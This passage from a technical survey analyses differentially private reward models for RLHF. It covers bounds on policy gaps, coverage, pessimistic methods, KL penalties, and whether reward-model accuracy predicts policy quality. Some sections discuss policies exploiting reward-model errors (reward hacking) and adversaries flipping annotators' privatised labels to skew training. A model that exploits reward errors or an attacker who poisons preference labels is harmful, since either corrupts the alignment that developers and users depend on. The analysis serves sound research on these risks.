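| 0.25 | 1.25 | −25% (worse than the reference) |

When the noise in each weight rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the policy goes from keeping most of its gain to falling below the model it started from. A typical true weight in this example is about 0.22 (1/√20), so the policy breaks even roughly where the noise in a weight is as large as the weight. The number of features also matters, because each one adds noise even if the true reward ignores it. With five features and the same total signal, noise of 0.25 would still leave 69% of the gain.

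A test that looked only at average reward could easily miss the loss. The trained policy's average true reward is η(|θ|² + θ·z), and since θ·z averages zero over the noise, the noise does not lower this reward on average. But the noise pushes the policy further from the reference in directions that add no true reward, which increases the penalty. The loss becomes visible when comparing policies that have moved equally far from the reference. With noise of 0.25, the trained policy earns only about two thirds of the reward that the best policy would earn at the same divergence.

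The theorems about private reward models require bounded features, but the features in this example are unbounded. The formula is exact here because the error z·φ has the same variance, |z|², under every policy between the best one and the trained one. In general, the variance differs between these policies, so the loss depends on which answers the intermediate policies are likely to give.

Simulations with bounded features show a similar threshold. Cho and Sun trained policies on private reward models with seven features at ε = 1, repeating each setting 30 times. At η = 1, the policy fell below the reference in 97% of runs with 100 comparisons, 13% with 500 and none with 1,000. At η = 0.5 and η = 2, this share also started at 80% or more and dropped steeply with more data. This fits the prediction that the break-even point depends mainly on the error in the weights.

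### Why a low average error is not enough

The bounds so far depend on the reward error on answers from the best policy, the trained policy or the policies in between. Developers can measure this error only on answers for which they have comparisons, and these answers usually come from the reference policy. They need coverage to bound the error on the first set of answers using the error on the second.

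Cho and Sun assume that no candidate policy gives any answer more than C times as often as the reference policy does. An average over a candidate policy's answers is then at most C times the average over the reference policy's answers, as long as the quantity is never negative. Squared error qualifies, so the gap is at most

η × C × (average squared error on the reference policy's answers).

The KL penalty helps to justify the assumption. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed-form policy can raise or lower the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^η. So C is at most about 2.7 at η = 1, 148 at η = 5 and 22,000 at η = 10. A wider reward range has the same effect as a larger η. A policy may stay well below these limits, but a bound that depends on C guarantees little when η is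 large and the penalty is therefore weak.

Developers who can collect new comparisons can avoid much of this problem. Zhao and colleagues analyse a two-stage method that starts with a rough reward model and the policy it produces. Once the rough and final scores are all within 1/η of the truth, every policy between the final one and the best one gives each answer at most e⁴ (about 55) times as often as the rough policy does, and this limit no longer grows with η. Coverage then adds a fixed number of comparisons to the total instead of multiplying it. A company with a fixed set of private comparisons cannot use this method.

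Without such limits, a low average error guarantees very little about the policy. Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how bad a policy can be when its reward model has a given average error on the training distribution. They express the error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and their results hold for rewards of any form, not only linear ones.

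Suppose a policy is trained without a penalty, and the data distribution gives every possible answer some positive probability. Then for any acceptable loss, a small enough average reward error guarantees that the policy's loss stays within that limit. But large errors on rare answers barely change the average, so the required accuracy depends on the probability of the rarest answer. A language model may well give every text a positive probability, but for most long texts that probability is so small that no realistic dataset could meet the requirement.

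The outlook is worse if we fix the acceptable error in advance, say at 1%. Suppose a bad policy's answers together make up less than 1% of the data. A reward model can then give those answers the top score, be correct about everything else, and still have an average error below 1%. The bad policy is optimal for that reward model. This condition is easy to meet in open-ended tasks, because many kinds of bad answers hardly ever occur in the data.

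Fluri and colleagues then add a penalty. They again assume that the data gives everything positive probability, and show that a small enough error guarantees a policy no worse than the reference on true reward. The penalty must vary continuously with the policy and be smallest at the reference, and the reference must not already be the best penalised policy. This guarantee is modest, because the unchanged reference policy would also satisfy it.

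Their negative result for the KL penalty assumes that every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy gives with sufficiently small probability. A rarer answer is more dangerous because its score can have a larger error for the same average error, and the policy responds exponentially to the error in the score. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average error is 0.01, and the reference policy gives a worthless answer once in a thousand times, the reward model can score that answer at 10. At η = 1, the trained policy then gives the worthless answer at least 89% of the time.

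This construction depends on a score far outside the true range. If developers clip the learned reward to between 0 and 1, the probability of the same answer can grow by at most a factor of e, so it cannot exceed 0.3%. The penalty therefore protects a policy only if the learned scores are also bounded, and the protection weakens as η times their range grows. This is consistent with the coverage that Wu, Yang and colleagues derive from the penalty.

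These negative results also concern the worst reward model that fits the description, not a typical one. Privacy noise is random, so it does not target rare bad answers. In a linear model with a few features, it cannot easily change a rare answer's score without also changing the scores of common ones. Still, the noise can by chance raise the scores of rare bad answers enough to make the policy worse.

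### Pessimism

In the four-answer example by Zhu and colleagues, a single comparison can make the policy choose a bad answer. The answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. One comparison is between B and C, and all the others are between A and B. B is a point worse than C but still has a 27% chance of winning their comparison. If B wins, maximum likelihood gives a positive weight to a feature that A and B share, when the true weight is −1. The policy then chooses A or B and loses at least a point compared with D. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this, because both answers have the feature.

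The pessimistic policy avoids this problem. To find it, the method of Zhu and colleagues draws a region around the usual estimate θ̂ that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and wide in the others. Each policy's cautious value is the lowest average reward that any weights in the region would give it, and the method picks the policy with the highest cautious value.

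This works because replacing the learned reward with the cautious value in the three-part split leaves only the error on the best policy's answers. The middle part is still at most zero, since the chosen policy has the highest cautious value. The overrating term is now at most zero too, because the cautious value does not exceed the true one as long as the region contains the true weights. The data therefore has to cover good answers, but no longer every answer the policy might shift toward during training, which nobody can know in advance.

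For a linear reward without a penalty, Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most of order √(d/n) times a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy's average features. They also construct problems on which no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, so pessimistic methods still need comparisons that cover the best policy.

Coverage here applies to features, not whole answers. In the four-answer example, D, the best answer, never appears in the data. But the feature that separates D from C also separates A from B, and nearly every comparison measures it. With enough data, the pessimistic policy therefore learns to choose D, while A and B receive a large deduction because of the feature that only one comparison measures.

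Pessimism also works with the KL penalty. Wu, Thareja and colleagues subtract a margin from each score that is larger where the data provides less information about the answer. They base the margin on how far two candidate rewards can disagree about an answer when they nearly agree on the reference policy's answers, ignoring any shift that applies equally to every answer to a prompt. If the lowered reward never exceeds the true one, apart from such a shift, the gap is at most η times the average squared error on the best policy's answers. This result combines the quadratic bound with the weaker coverage condition. The margin must also allow for the privacy noise, which makes it about 2.2 times as wide under randomised response at ε = 1.

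The region of plausible weights is hard to compute for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalties developers already use can serve as a rough substitute, since they keep the policy near answers the data covers. Wu, Yang and colleagues later supported this by proving that, with a KL penalty, a policy trained on the plain estimate reaches the same 1/n rate as earlier pessimistic methods. In their simulations, the two approaches performed about equally well.

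The plain estimate is still not safe on every dataset, because the result requires the data to cover the best policy's answers. Keeping the policy close to the reference helps little if the comparisons come from somewhere else. In the four-answer example, a penalty would limit how often the policy gave A or B, but the wrong weight and part of the loss would remain no matter how many comparisons of A with B developers added. The protection also weakens quickly as developers relax the penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss for policies that keep collecting comparisons during training, and it grows in proportion to e^η.

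## What is proved about policies trained on private rewards?

Researchers prove guarantees for a policy by bounding the error in the private reward model and then carrying that error through policy training. The policy's gap from optimal shrinks as 1/√n in some theorems and as 1/n in others, where n is the sample size, and privacy may multiply the whole gap or add only a tiny term. Most of this variation comes from how researchers measure the policy's performance and whether annotators have to trust the company with their true labels.

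As before, s = (e^ε−1)/(e^ε+1) is the fraction of a preference that remains after randomised response, and κ measures how well the comparisons cover the least-covered of the d feature directions.

### Average reward under local privacy

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues give two bounds, in remarks rather than theorems, for policies trained on labels privatised by randomised response. Both bounds are on a policy's average true reward, without a KL penalty.

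One is for a greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its gap is at most of the order of

(L²/(γκ)) × (1/s) × 1/√n,

where L is the greatest length of a feature vector and 1/γ is the constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The number of features seems to be missing, but it is hidden in κ. Vectors of limited length have to share that length among d directions, so κ is at most of the order of L²/d. Even with the best possible coverage, the gap is therefore of the order of d/(γs√n).

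The other bound is for a pessimistic policy. It has the order (L/γ) × (1/s) × √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for coverage.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) identifies a weakness in that coverage factor that also affects the non-private bound of Zhu and colleagues. If a feature has the same value for every answer, comparisons cannot reveal its weight, and the weight cannot affect any ranking. But a bound based on uncertainty about the policy's features, rather than about differences between answers, still includes uncertainty about that weight. The coverage factor can then grow as √n and cancel the 1/√n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. Subtracting a suitable vector from the features avoids this, but the earlier papers gave little guidance on how to choose it.

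Zhou and colleagues subtract the average features of a reference policy's answers. Their pessimistic policy then falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most the order of

(d/(γs)) × √(M/n).

M is large if the comparison policy's answers differ from the reference answers in ways that the pairs in the dataset rarely do. The comparison policy doesn't have to be the best one, so the guarantee is still useful if the data covers a fairly good policy well and the best policy badly. The same analysis gives DPO a 1/(s√n) rate under local privacy, but without pessimism, M has to be small for every policy in the class.

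### Tampering before and after the noise

Zhou and colleagues also allow an adversary to inspect the data and change a fraction α of the labels. The damage depends on whether the adversary acts before or after randomised response.

Their method corrects for the flips by giving each reported label a new value. At ε = 1, a reported win counts as 1.58 and a reported loss as −0.58, which average out to the true 1 or 0. An adversary who changes a true label shifts the average value of its report by 1, but one who changes the report itself shifts the value by 2.16, or 1/s, because the correction scales up a change that the noise did not first shrink. If the adversary turns 1% of the reports on a pair of answers from losses into wins, the estimated win rate rises by 2.2 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 20 points at ε = 0.1. Changing the same share of true labels raises it by one point at either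 setting.

The policy bounds follow the same pattern. Tampering before the noise is added contributes a term proportional to √α, and tampering afterwards multiplies that term by 1/s. With full coverage, α replaces √α, but the factor of 1/s remains. None of these terms shrink as the dataset grows. Zhou and colleagues think the 1/s factor is probably unavoidable with full coverage, but suspect that a better analysis could reduce it to √(1/s) when coverage is not full.

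This is a practical problem for local privacy because the noise is added on the annotator's side. An annotator who bypasses the randomiser and sends a chosen label has the larger influence, and the company cannot tell that label from an honest one.

### Why the KL penalty changes the rate

The penalised gap depends on the squared reward error, which is of order d/(s²n) under local label privacy. The rate therefore improves from 1/√n to 1/n, even though the reward model is no more accurate.

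Squaring also changes the privacy factor from 1/s to 1/s². At ε = 0.1, privacy multiplies the bound on the average-reward loss by 20 and the bound on the penalised gap by 400. In both cases, developers need 1/s² times as many labels to reach the gap they would have had without privacy.

The 1/√n rate returns if we judge the penalised policy by its average reward. Let π_c be any comparison policy. The best penalised policy has at least as high a penalised value as π_c, and the average reward of the trained policy π̂ is at least its own penalised value. So

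(average reward of π_c) − (average reward of π̂) ≤ KL(π_c ‖ π₀)/η + (penalised gap of π̂).

A larger η reduces the first term, but the penalised gap grows in proportion to η. If that gap is ηd/(s²n), the best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

(2/s) × √(d × KL(π_c ‖ π₀)/n).

This has one factor of 1/√n and one of 1/s, as do the bounds without a penalty. (The calculation optimistically assumes that coverage does not get worse as η grows.) The 1/n theorems are therefore compatible with the 1/√n theorems, and neither implies that one training method produces better answers than the other.

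### Local privacy with the penalty

Wu, Thareja and colleagues prove the 1/n rate under local label privacy for their pessimistic method, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood with the flips built in. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the penalised gap is at most of the order of

η × D² × (e^R/s²) × (log N)/n,

plus a small approximation error. D² measures how well the data covers the best policy's answers. N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate closely, so the theorem is not limited to linear rewards. For a linear reward, log N is roughly d.

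For ε up to 1, they also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n, ε, η and log N. The proof uses a large family of problems in which the best answer can differ from prompt to prompt, so the learner must infer many separate preferences from noisy labels. The lower bound applies to every method with local label privacy, so no other way of adding noise to the labels could improve the rate. But it lacks the upper bound's factor of e^R, so the two bounds can differ greatly in size.

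The paper shortens 1/s² to 1/(e^ε−1)², which is fine for comparing rates but not for calculating actual values. At ε = 1, the short form leaves out a factor of about 14 and would make the private gap a third of the non-private one.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues also study an online version, in which the algorithm keeps collecting comparisons as it learns. In each round it gives two answers to a new prompt. One comes from the closed-form policy for the current reward estimate, and the other from a policy that adds a bonus to answers whose rewards are still uncertain. The person's choice goes through randomised response, and the algorithm then refits the reward.

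The measure of success is regret, which here is the sum of the bonus policy's penalised gaps over all T rounds. It is at most of the order of

η × d_E × (e^(2R)/s²) × log(NT).

The eluder dimension d_E describes, roughly, how often a new answer can still surprise the learner after it has fitted all the earlier ones. This dimension replaces the coverage condition because the algorithm can collect the comparisons it lacks. Increasing the number of rounds from 1,000 to 1,000,000 at most doubles this bound, whereas regret that grew as √T would rise about 32-fold. But Wu, Thareja and colleagues say that such algorithms are often computationally intractable for large classes of reward functions, and they tested only the offline method in experiments.

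### Central privacy with the penalty

Cho and Sun bound the penalised gap under central record privacy, for the closed-form policy of a linear reward trained with DP-SGD. With high probability over both the data and the noise, it is at most of the order of

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term comes from sampling error and the second from the privacy noise, which moves the weights by about √d/(nε) before squaring.

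Their lower bound for any method with this kind of privacy is of the order of

max{d/n, min(1/(nε), d/(n²ε²))}.

The privacy part comes from an example with d equally common prompts. Only one prompt has answers that differ in reward, and the learner has to find out which of its two answers is better. About n/d of the n comparisons concern that prompt. If the two rewards differ by a small amount c, swapping which answer is better would change only about (n/d) × (c/2) labels. Differential privacy hides a change of about 1/ε records, so a private learner cannot reliably detect a difference in reward below roughly 2d/(nε).

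With 20 prompts, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, a lead of 0.4 would affect only about 10 labels. Choosing the wrong side causes a loss of about ηc²/8 on that prompt, which comes up one time in d. Since c is on the order of d/(nε), the average loss is on the order of ηd/(n²ε²). When n is small and the hidden lead is large, the loss grows only in proportion to c, which gives the 1/(nε) term.

| Result | Privacy | Policy judged by | Order of the gap | Coverage needed |
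|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, greedy | Local, labels | Average reward | 1/(sκ√n) | Every feature direction |
| Zhou and colleagues, pessimistic | Local, labels | Average reward | (d/s) × √(M/n) | The comparison policy |
| Wu, Thareja and colleagues, offline | Local, labels | Penalised value | ηd/(s²n) for a linear reward | The best policy |
| Cho and Sun | Central, records | Penalised value | ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²) | Every policy and every feature direction |

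The next table compares the two penalised results at d = 20, n = 10,000 and η = 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| ε | Gap without privacy | Gap with local label privacy | Amount that central record privacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.00002 |

Central privacy adds far less error here, even though it protects the prompt and both answers as well as the label. But the values in the last column are so small that the omitted constants matter.

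### Is central privacy really almost free?

Cho and Sun conclude that privacy becomes negligible once n exceeds about 1/ε². They also describe a range of n, from d/ε to 1/ε², in which privacy dominates the gap and their upper and lower bounds agree. That range exists only if ε is below 1/d, where d is the number of features. This means ε must be below 0.05 for 20 features, and below 0.0005 for the 2,048 features of the reward model in their language model experiment. The experiment uses values of ε from 0.5 to 2.

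At such values, the effect of privacy in the formula becomes negligible almost immediately, with the crossover at four comparisons for ε = 0.5 and at one for ε = 1. With 1,000 comparisons, relaxing ε from 1 to 2 should therefore change the gap by less than 0.1%, but in the simulation with seven features and η = 1, the gap fell by more than half, from about 0.043 to 0.020.

We can estimate how much of the gap comes from privacy by writing the gap at n = 1,000 as a + b/ε², where a is the sampling error. The two results give a = 0.012 and b = 0.031, so privacy accounts for about 70% of the gap at ε = 1. The two terms would be equal at ε = 1 if n were about 2,500.

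This is a rough estimate, because it fits two unknowns to two averages of 30 runs each. It also fails a check at n = 500, where the gap would be about 0.15 if a shrank as 1/n and b as 1/n², but Cho and Sun's results imply about 0.07. One possible reason is that the quadratic formula holds only for small errors. At n = 500, the policy was losing about two thirds of the attainable gain, and the loss probably grows more slowly than the squared error there. The simulations also used a standard software library for DP-SGD instead of the exact procedure in the theorem, so some of the gap may come from incomplete training.

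Part of the discrepancy comes from treating κ as a constant. In Cho and Sun's proof, the squared sampling error in the weights scales as 1/κ, while the squared privacy error scales as L²/κ². Including these factors moves the crossover from 1/ε² to about L²/(κε²). Since κ cannot exceed 2L²/d when the two answers are independent draws, the crossover is at least on the order of d/ε².

In the simulation, L² is 16/3 and κ is at most 8/45, which raises the crossover at ε = 1 from 1 to at least 30. The numerical factors visible in the proof raise it to about 480. The proof also has logarithmic factors that could multiply the privacy term by nearly 4,000, which would raise the crossover to almost two million. The fitted value of 2,500 is well within this range, so the omitted factors can easily explain it. However, developers cannot use the theorem to calculate how many comparisons they need.

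The theorem does not cover this simulation because it requires the number of comparisons, n, to be at least (32L²/κ) × log(d/ρ), where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. For these features, that is about 1,900 comparisons even if ρ is close to 1, and about 4,700 if ρ is 5%.

The claim that the upper and lower bounds match has a similar problem. In the lower-bound example, only one of the d features varies, so κ is zero and the upper bound does not apply. Giving each prompt its own feature would fix the example, but κ would then be 1/(2d), and the upper bound's privacy term would grow as d³ while the lower bound still grows as d. The true dependence may lie in between. For a related estimation problem, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues mention a lower bound that grows as d² when whole records are protected, whereas their own bound for protecting labels grows as d.

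Even so, central privacy probably keeps its advantage. At n = 10,000 and ε = 1, it would add about 0.0005 to the gap if the fitted crossover of 2,500 also applied with 20 features, or about 0.0014 if the crossover grew in proportion to d. Both figures are thousands of times larger than the one in the table, but smaller than the 0.007 that local privacy adds.

### What the theorems assume about the model

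All these guarantees assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true reward. These assumptions almost certainly fail for fine-tuned language models, because people disagree about what makes a good answer and a linear function of frozen features cannot capture everything they value. The mismatch leaves an error that neither more data nor a larger ε removes. Cho and Sun suspect such a limit in their language model experiment, where relaxing the privacy budget barely improved the reward model's accuracy.

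The theorems also assume bounded rewards. Developers can bound the learned reward by clipping it, but the constants may then make the guarantee useless. Wu, Thareja and colleagues clip their language model's rewards to between −5 and 5, so R is 10 and e^R is about 22,000. With their 38,821 training comparisons, ε = 2 and η = 1, the bound would be about 20, twice the full range of the rewards, even for a linear reward with 20 features and a coverage factor of 1. Their reward model is a fully fine-tuned network with about a billion weights, for which log N would be far larger.

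The coverage condition is harder to meet. Cho and Sun assume that both answers in every comparison come from the reference policy. This assumption fails in their experiment, where the comparisons come from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 and the reference policy is Gemma, a Google model from 2024. The experiment also used too few comparisons. With 2,048 features, κ is at most L²/1,024, and the theorem needs at least 350,000 comparisons for a 5% probability of failure, but the experiment trained on 32,000. Pessimistic methods have a weaker coverage condition, but developers cannot check it because they do not know in advance what a good policy's answers would look like.

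Finally, the theorems assume that developers find the exact policy that the method defines, which is infeasible for a language model. Developers use PPO or best-of-N instead. If PPO falls short of the exact policy, the shortfall adds to the gap. Cho and Sun use best-of-N for language models, but it is a different policy from the one in their theorem.

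## Does a less accurate reward model always train a worse policy?

The theorems compare a reward model with the true reward, which developers cannot observe. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing is right half the time. In experiments without privacy noise, less accurate reward models tend to train worse policies, but only roughly, and a few experiments seem to show the opposite. If privacy noise lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%, a somewhat worse policy is therefore to be expected but not guaranteed.

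### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made imperfect reward models by randomly flipping a share of the training labels, as randomised response does. They fine-tuned ten copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each copy. One share was 15%, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.7.

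They then used each of the ten models in turn as the "gold" reward, a stand-in for the truth, and treated the other nine as estimates of it. For each pairing, they optimised a policy against the estimate and measured what share of the possible gain in gold reward it kept. If training on the gold model raises the gold reward by 2 points and training on an estimate raises it by 1.5, the policy keeps 75% of the gain.

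Across the 90 pairings, the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.) Wen and colleagues call the link weak, and reward models of similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. In further PPO runs, the correlation was 0.67 with a KL penalty at η = 20 and 0.48 without one. Part of that difference may be chance, because the main experiment also used no penalty and its correlation was 0.61.

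In most pairings, the gold model was itself trained on flipped labels. The pairings whose gold model was trained only on true labels are closer to the privacy problem. In those pairings, the gold reward hardly fell as best-of-N chose from more answers. When the 15% model was the gold model, the gold reward fell for nearly every estimate.

A simple model shows when accuracy would be enough. Suppose that true rewards are Gaussian and each learned score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true rewards over answers to the same prompt. Then

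accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and best-of-N achieves a share ρ of the gain it would achieve with the true reward. At 75% accuracy ρ is 0.71, and at 60% it is 0.31. Under these assumptions, two equally accurate reward models always select equally good answers. Wen and colleagues compared an equivalent relationship with their best-of-N results and found outliers, probably because one wrong weight shifts many scores together, so real reward errors are not independent.

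### Can lower accuracy help?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models train the best policies. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a family of small language models from Google, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped training these reward models at different points, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

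Several features of the design could produce this result even if accuracy never does harm:

- The judges were other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These are at most about a point above the best reward models used for training, so the judges could easily misjudge small differences between policies.
- Chen and colleagues looked for the best result over many combinations of reward model and training length. Only one reward model per task is the most accurate, so the best of many noisy results would usually come from another one.
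- The less accurate reward models had also trained for less time, which can change how far apart they score different answers.
- PPO stopped once the policy had moved a set distance from the reference, so the runs did not necessarily have equal length.

Chen and colleagues themselves caution that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar reversal with larger models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges were better in seven of eight matched comparisons.

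The result may also depend on which model supplied the gold ratings. That model had 32 billion parameters and was a verdict-only judge trained in the same way as the winning judges, so they may share preferences about unusual stories that the reasoning judges lack. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

The length of policy training could even reverse the result. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained on the 83% judge reached a peak gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained on the 60% judge had a rating of 542. A developer would therefore prefer the more accurate judge if they stopped training at the peak, but the less accurate one if they looked only at the end.

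These results are better evidence that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model than that the model's errors are useful. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger verdict-only judges kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when the judges were larger than the policy.

### Rewards that barely separate the answers

A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. PPO and similar methods sample answers from the policy, then make those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The size of the change depends on how far each score is from the average. If a policy's usual answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, each update will change the policy little, even if the scores rank the answers correctly.

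Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the learned scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum training time rises tenfold. This bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, an almost completely inaccurate reward model can still train the policy quickly by scoring one good answer far above all the others.

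In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO, a simpler method related to PPO. For the true reward, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between answers' true rewards without changing their ranking, so it was 100% accurate but had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

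The sixth reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the artificial one helps make the correlation with accuracy negative.

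The advantage of high variance may also be temporary. With longer training on the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward while moving less from the reference policy. In a test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

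An error in the reward model can also help directly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) simulates a policy with one excellent answer worth 1, a more common answer worth 0.8 and bad answers worth −1. Training on the true reward first concentrated the policy on the 0.8 answer, where it stalled. When the reward model wrongly gave that answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. But this works only if the error lowers the score of a common, mediocre answer and leaves the best answer's score alone. Privacy noise is random and could just as easily lower the best answer's score instead.

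Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on answers the initial policy rarely gives have little effect over a limited period of training. The earlier worst-case examples of rare bad answers are therefore less worrying for short runs. For the result to hold as training gets longer, those answers must be exponentially rarer.

They then trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters using each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in true reward was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A modified accuracy measure, which ignores ranking mistakes when the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, usually correlated more strongly with the gain, but also stayed below 0.4.

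### Best-of-N and PPO need different things

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Accuracy also predicts best-of-N results well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

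The link between reward model accuracy and policy quality was much looser with PPO. Experiments that trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models found that low benchmark scores gave a rough warning of poor results. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, on a benchmark where guessing would score 25, produced about equally good policies. Policy quality fell when the reward model was built from a different model family than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. A private reward model might therefore lose several points of accuracy without visibly harming the policy under PPO, as long as it has neither of these mismatches.

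Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can also train policies of different quality. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with 14 and 32 billion parameters whose accuracies differed by less than a point on three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving with the smaller judge but collapsed with the larger one, even though its learned reward rose steadily in both cases. The larger judge more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it had bullet points. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO.

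Lai and colleagues found that judges' accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of their verdicts that were right for the right reason. The comparison is somewhat unfair to accuracy, because the study used few judges and their accuracies on one benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%. Still, the result fits the idea that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors.

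### What this implies for private reward models

None of these experiments used differential privacy, so applying their results to private reward models requires inference. The next table gives predictions from the earlier example with 20 Gaussian features. It compares a reward whose differences have all shrunk to 46% of their true size with rewards that have random noise in their weights. Small differences shrink by this much under uncorrected flips at ε = 1. Accuracy is how often a reward ranks two answers from the reference policy in their true order.

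| Error in the reward | Reward variance (true reward = 1) | Accuracy | Attainable gain kept | Gain kept with the best η for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences shrunk to 46% | 0.21 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.10 in each weight | 1.20 | 87% | 80% | 83% |
| Noise of 0.20 in each weight | 1.80 | 77% | 20% | 56% |
| Noise of 0.25 in each weight | 2.25 | 73% | −25% | 44% |

(The noise has its average size and is unrelated to the true weights. The last column lets developers choose a new η for training, but judges the policy by the original one.)

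Shrinkage reduces the gain by 29% despite perfect accuracy, because it has the same effect as a smaller η. Raising η restores the full gain. Noise in the weights increases the variance without adding any information about which answers are better. A developer who chose the reward model with the most variance would therefore pick the worst of the four. A developer who saw an accuracy of 73% might not suspect that the policy had become worse than the reference.

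Shrinkage can also slow training. Without a KL penalty, plain gradient training on the shrunken reward follows the same path as before but takes 2.2 times as long. Developers can often remove this delay, even without knowing its cause, by raising the learning rate or by putting the rewards on a standard scale, as Razin and colleagues did before comparing their reward models. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, rescales rewards automatically. It subtracts the average score of a group of answers and divides by the scores' standard deviation, so a uniform shrinkage cancels (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026). A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the shrinkage remains.

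Rescaling cannot undo all the damage from uncorrected flips, because prompts with very good and very bad answers lose the most variance. Rescaling also enlarges the random error along with the signal.

Noise has a different effect when it flips the rewards during policy training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, the learning signal is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For randomised response this quantity is s, or 0.46 at ε = 1. Dividing by the standard deviation does not restore the signal, because the flips also add variance. A reward model trained on flipped labels is less affected, since it averages over many labels and then gives the same answer the same score every time.

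An experiment could separate the effect of shrinkage from that of noise in the weights by fitting reward models to the same comparisons with uncorrected flips, corrected flips and central noise, then training policies on each model with and without rescaled rewards. If shrinkage is the main problem, rescaling should make the policy trained on the uncorrected model nearly as good as the one trained on the corrected model. If noise in the weights is the main problem, the learned reward should rise faster than the true reward during training, and rescaling should help only up to a limit.

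### Better measurements than accuracy

The most informative single number is probably ρ, the correlation between learned and true rewards over the policy's own answers to the same prompt. In the Gaussian example, ρ² is the share of the gain that training on a noisy reward can achieve at the best η. Unlike accuracy, ρ gives more weight to large mistakes than to near-ties. Developers need a trusted judge or fresh human ratings to estimate ρ.

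Researchers should compute ρ within each prompt and then average across prompts. Otherwise, a reward model can get a high ρ just by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, which does not help a policy choose between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about best-of-N and suggests that it also applies to RLHF, though the paper does not train any policies.

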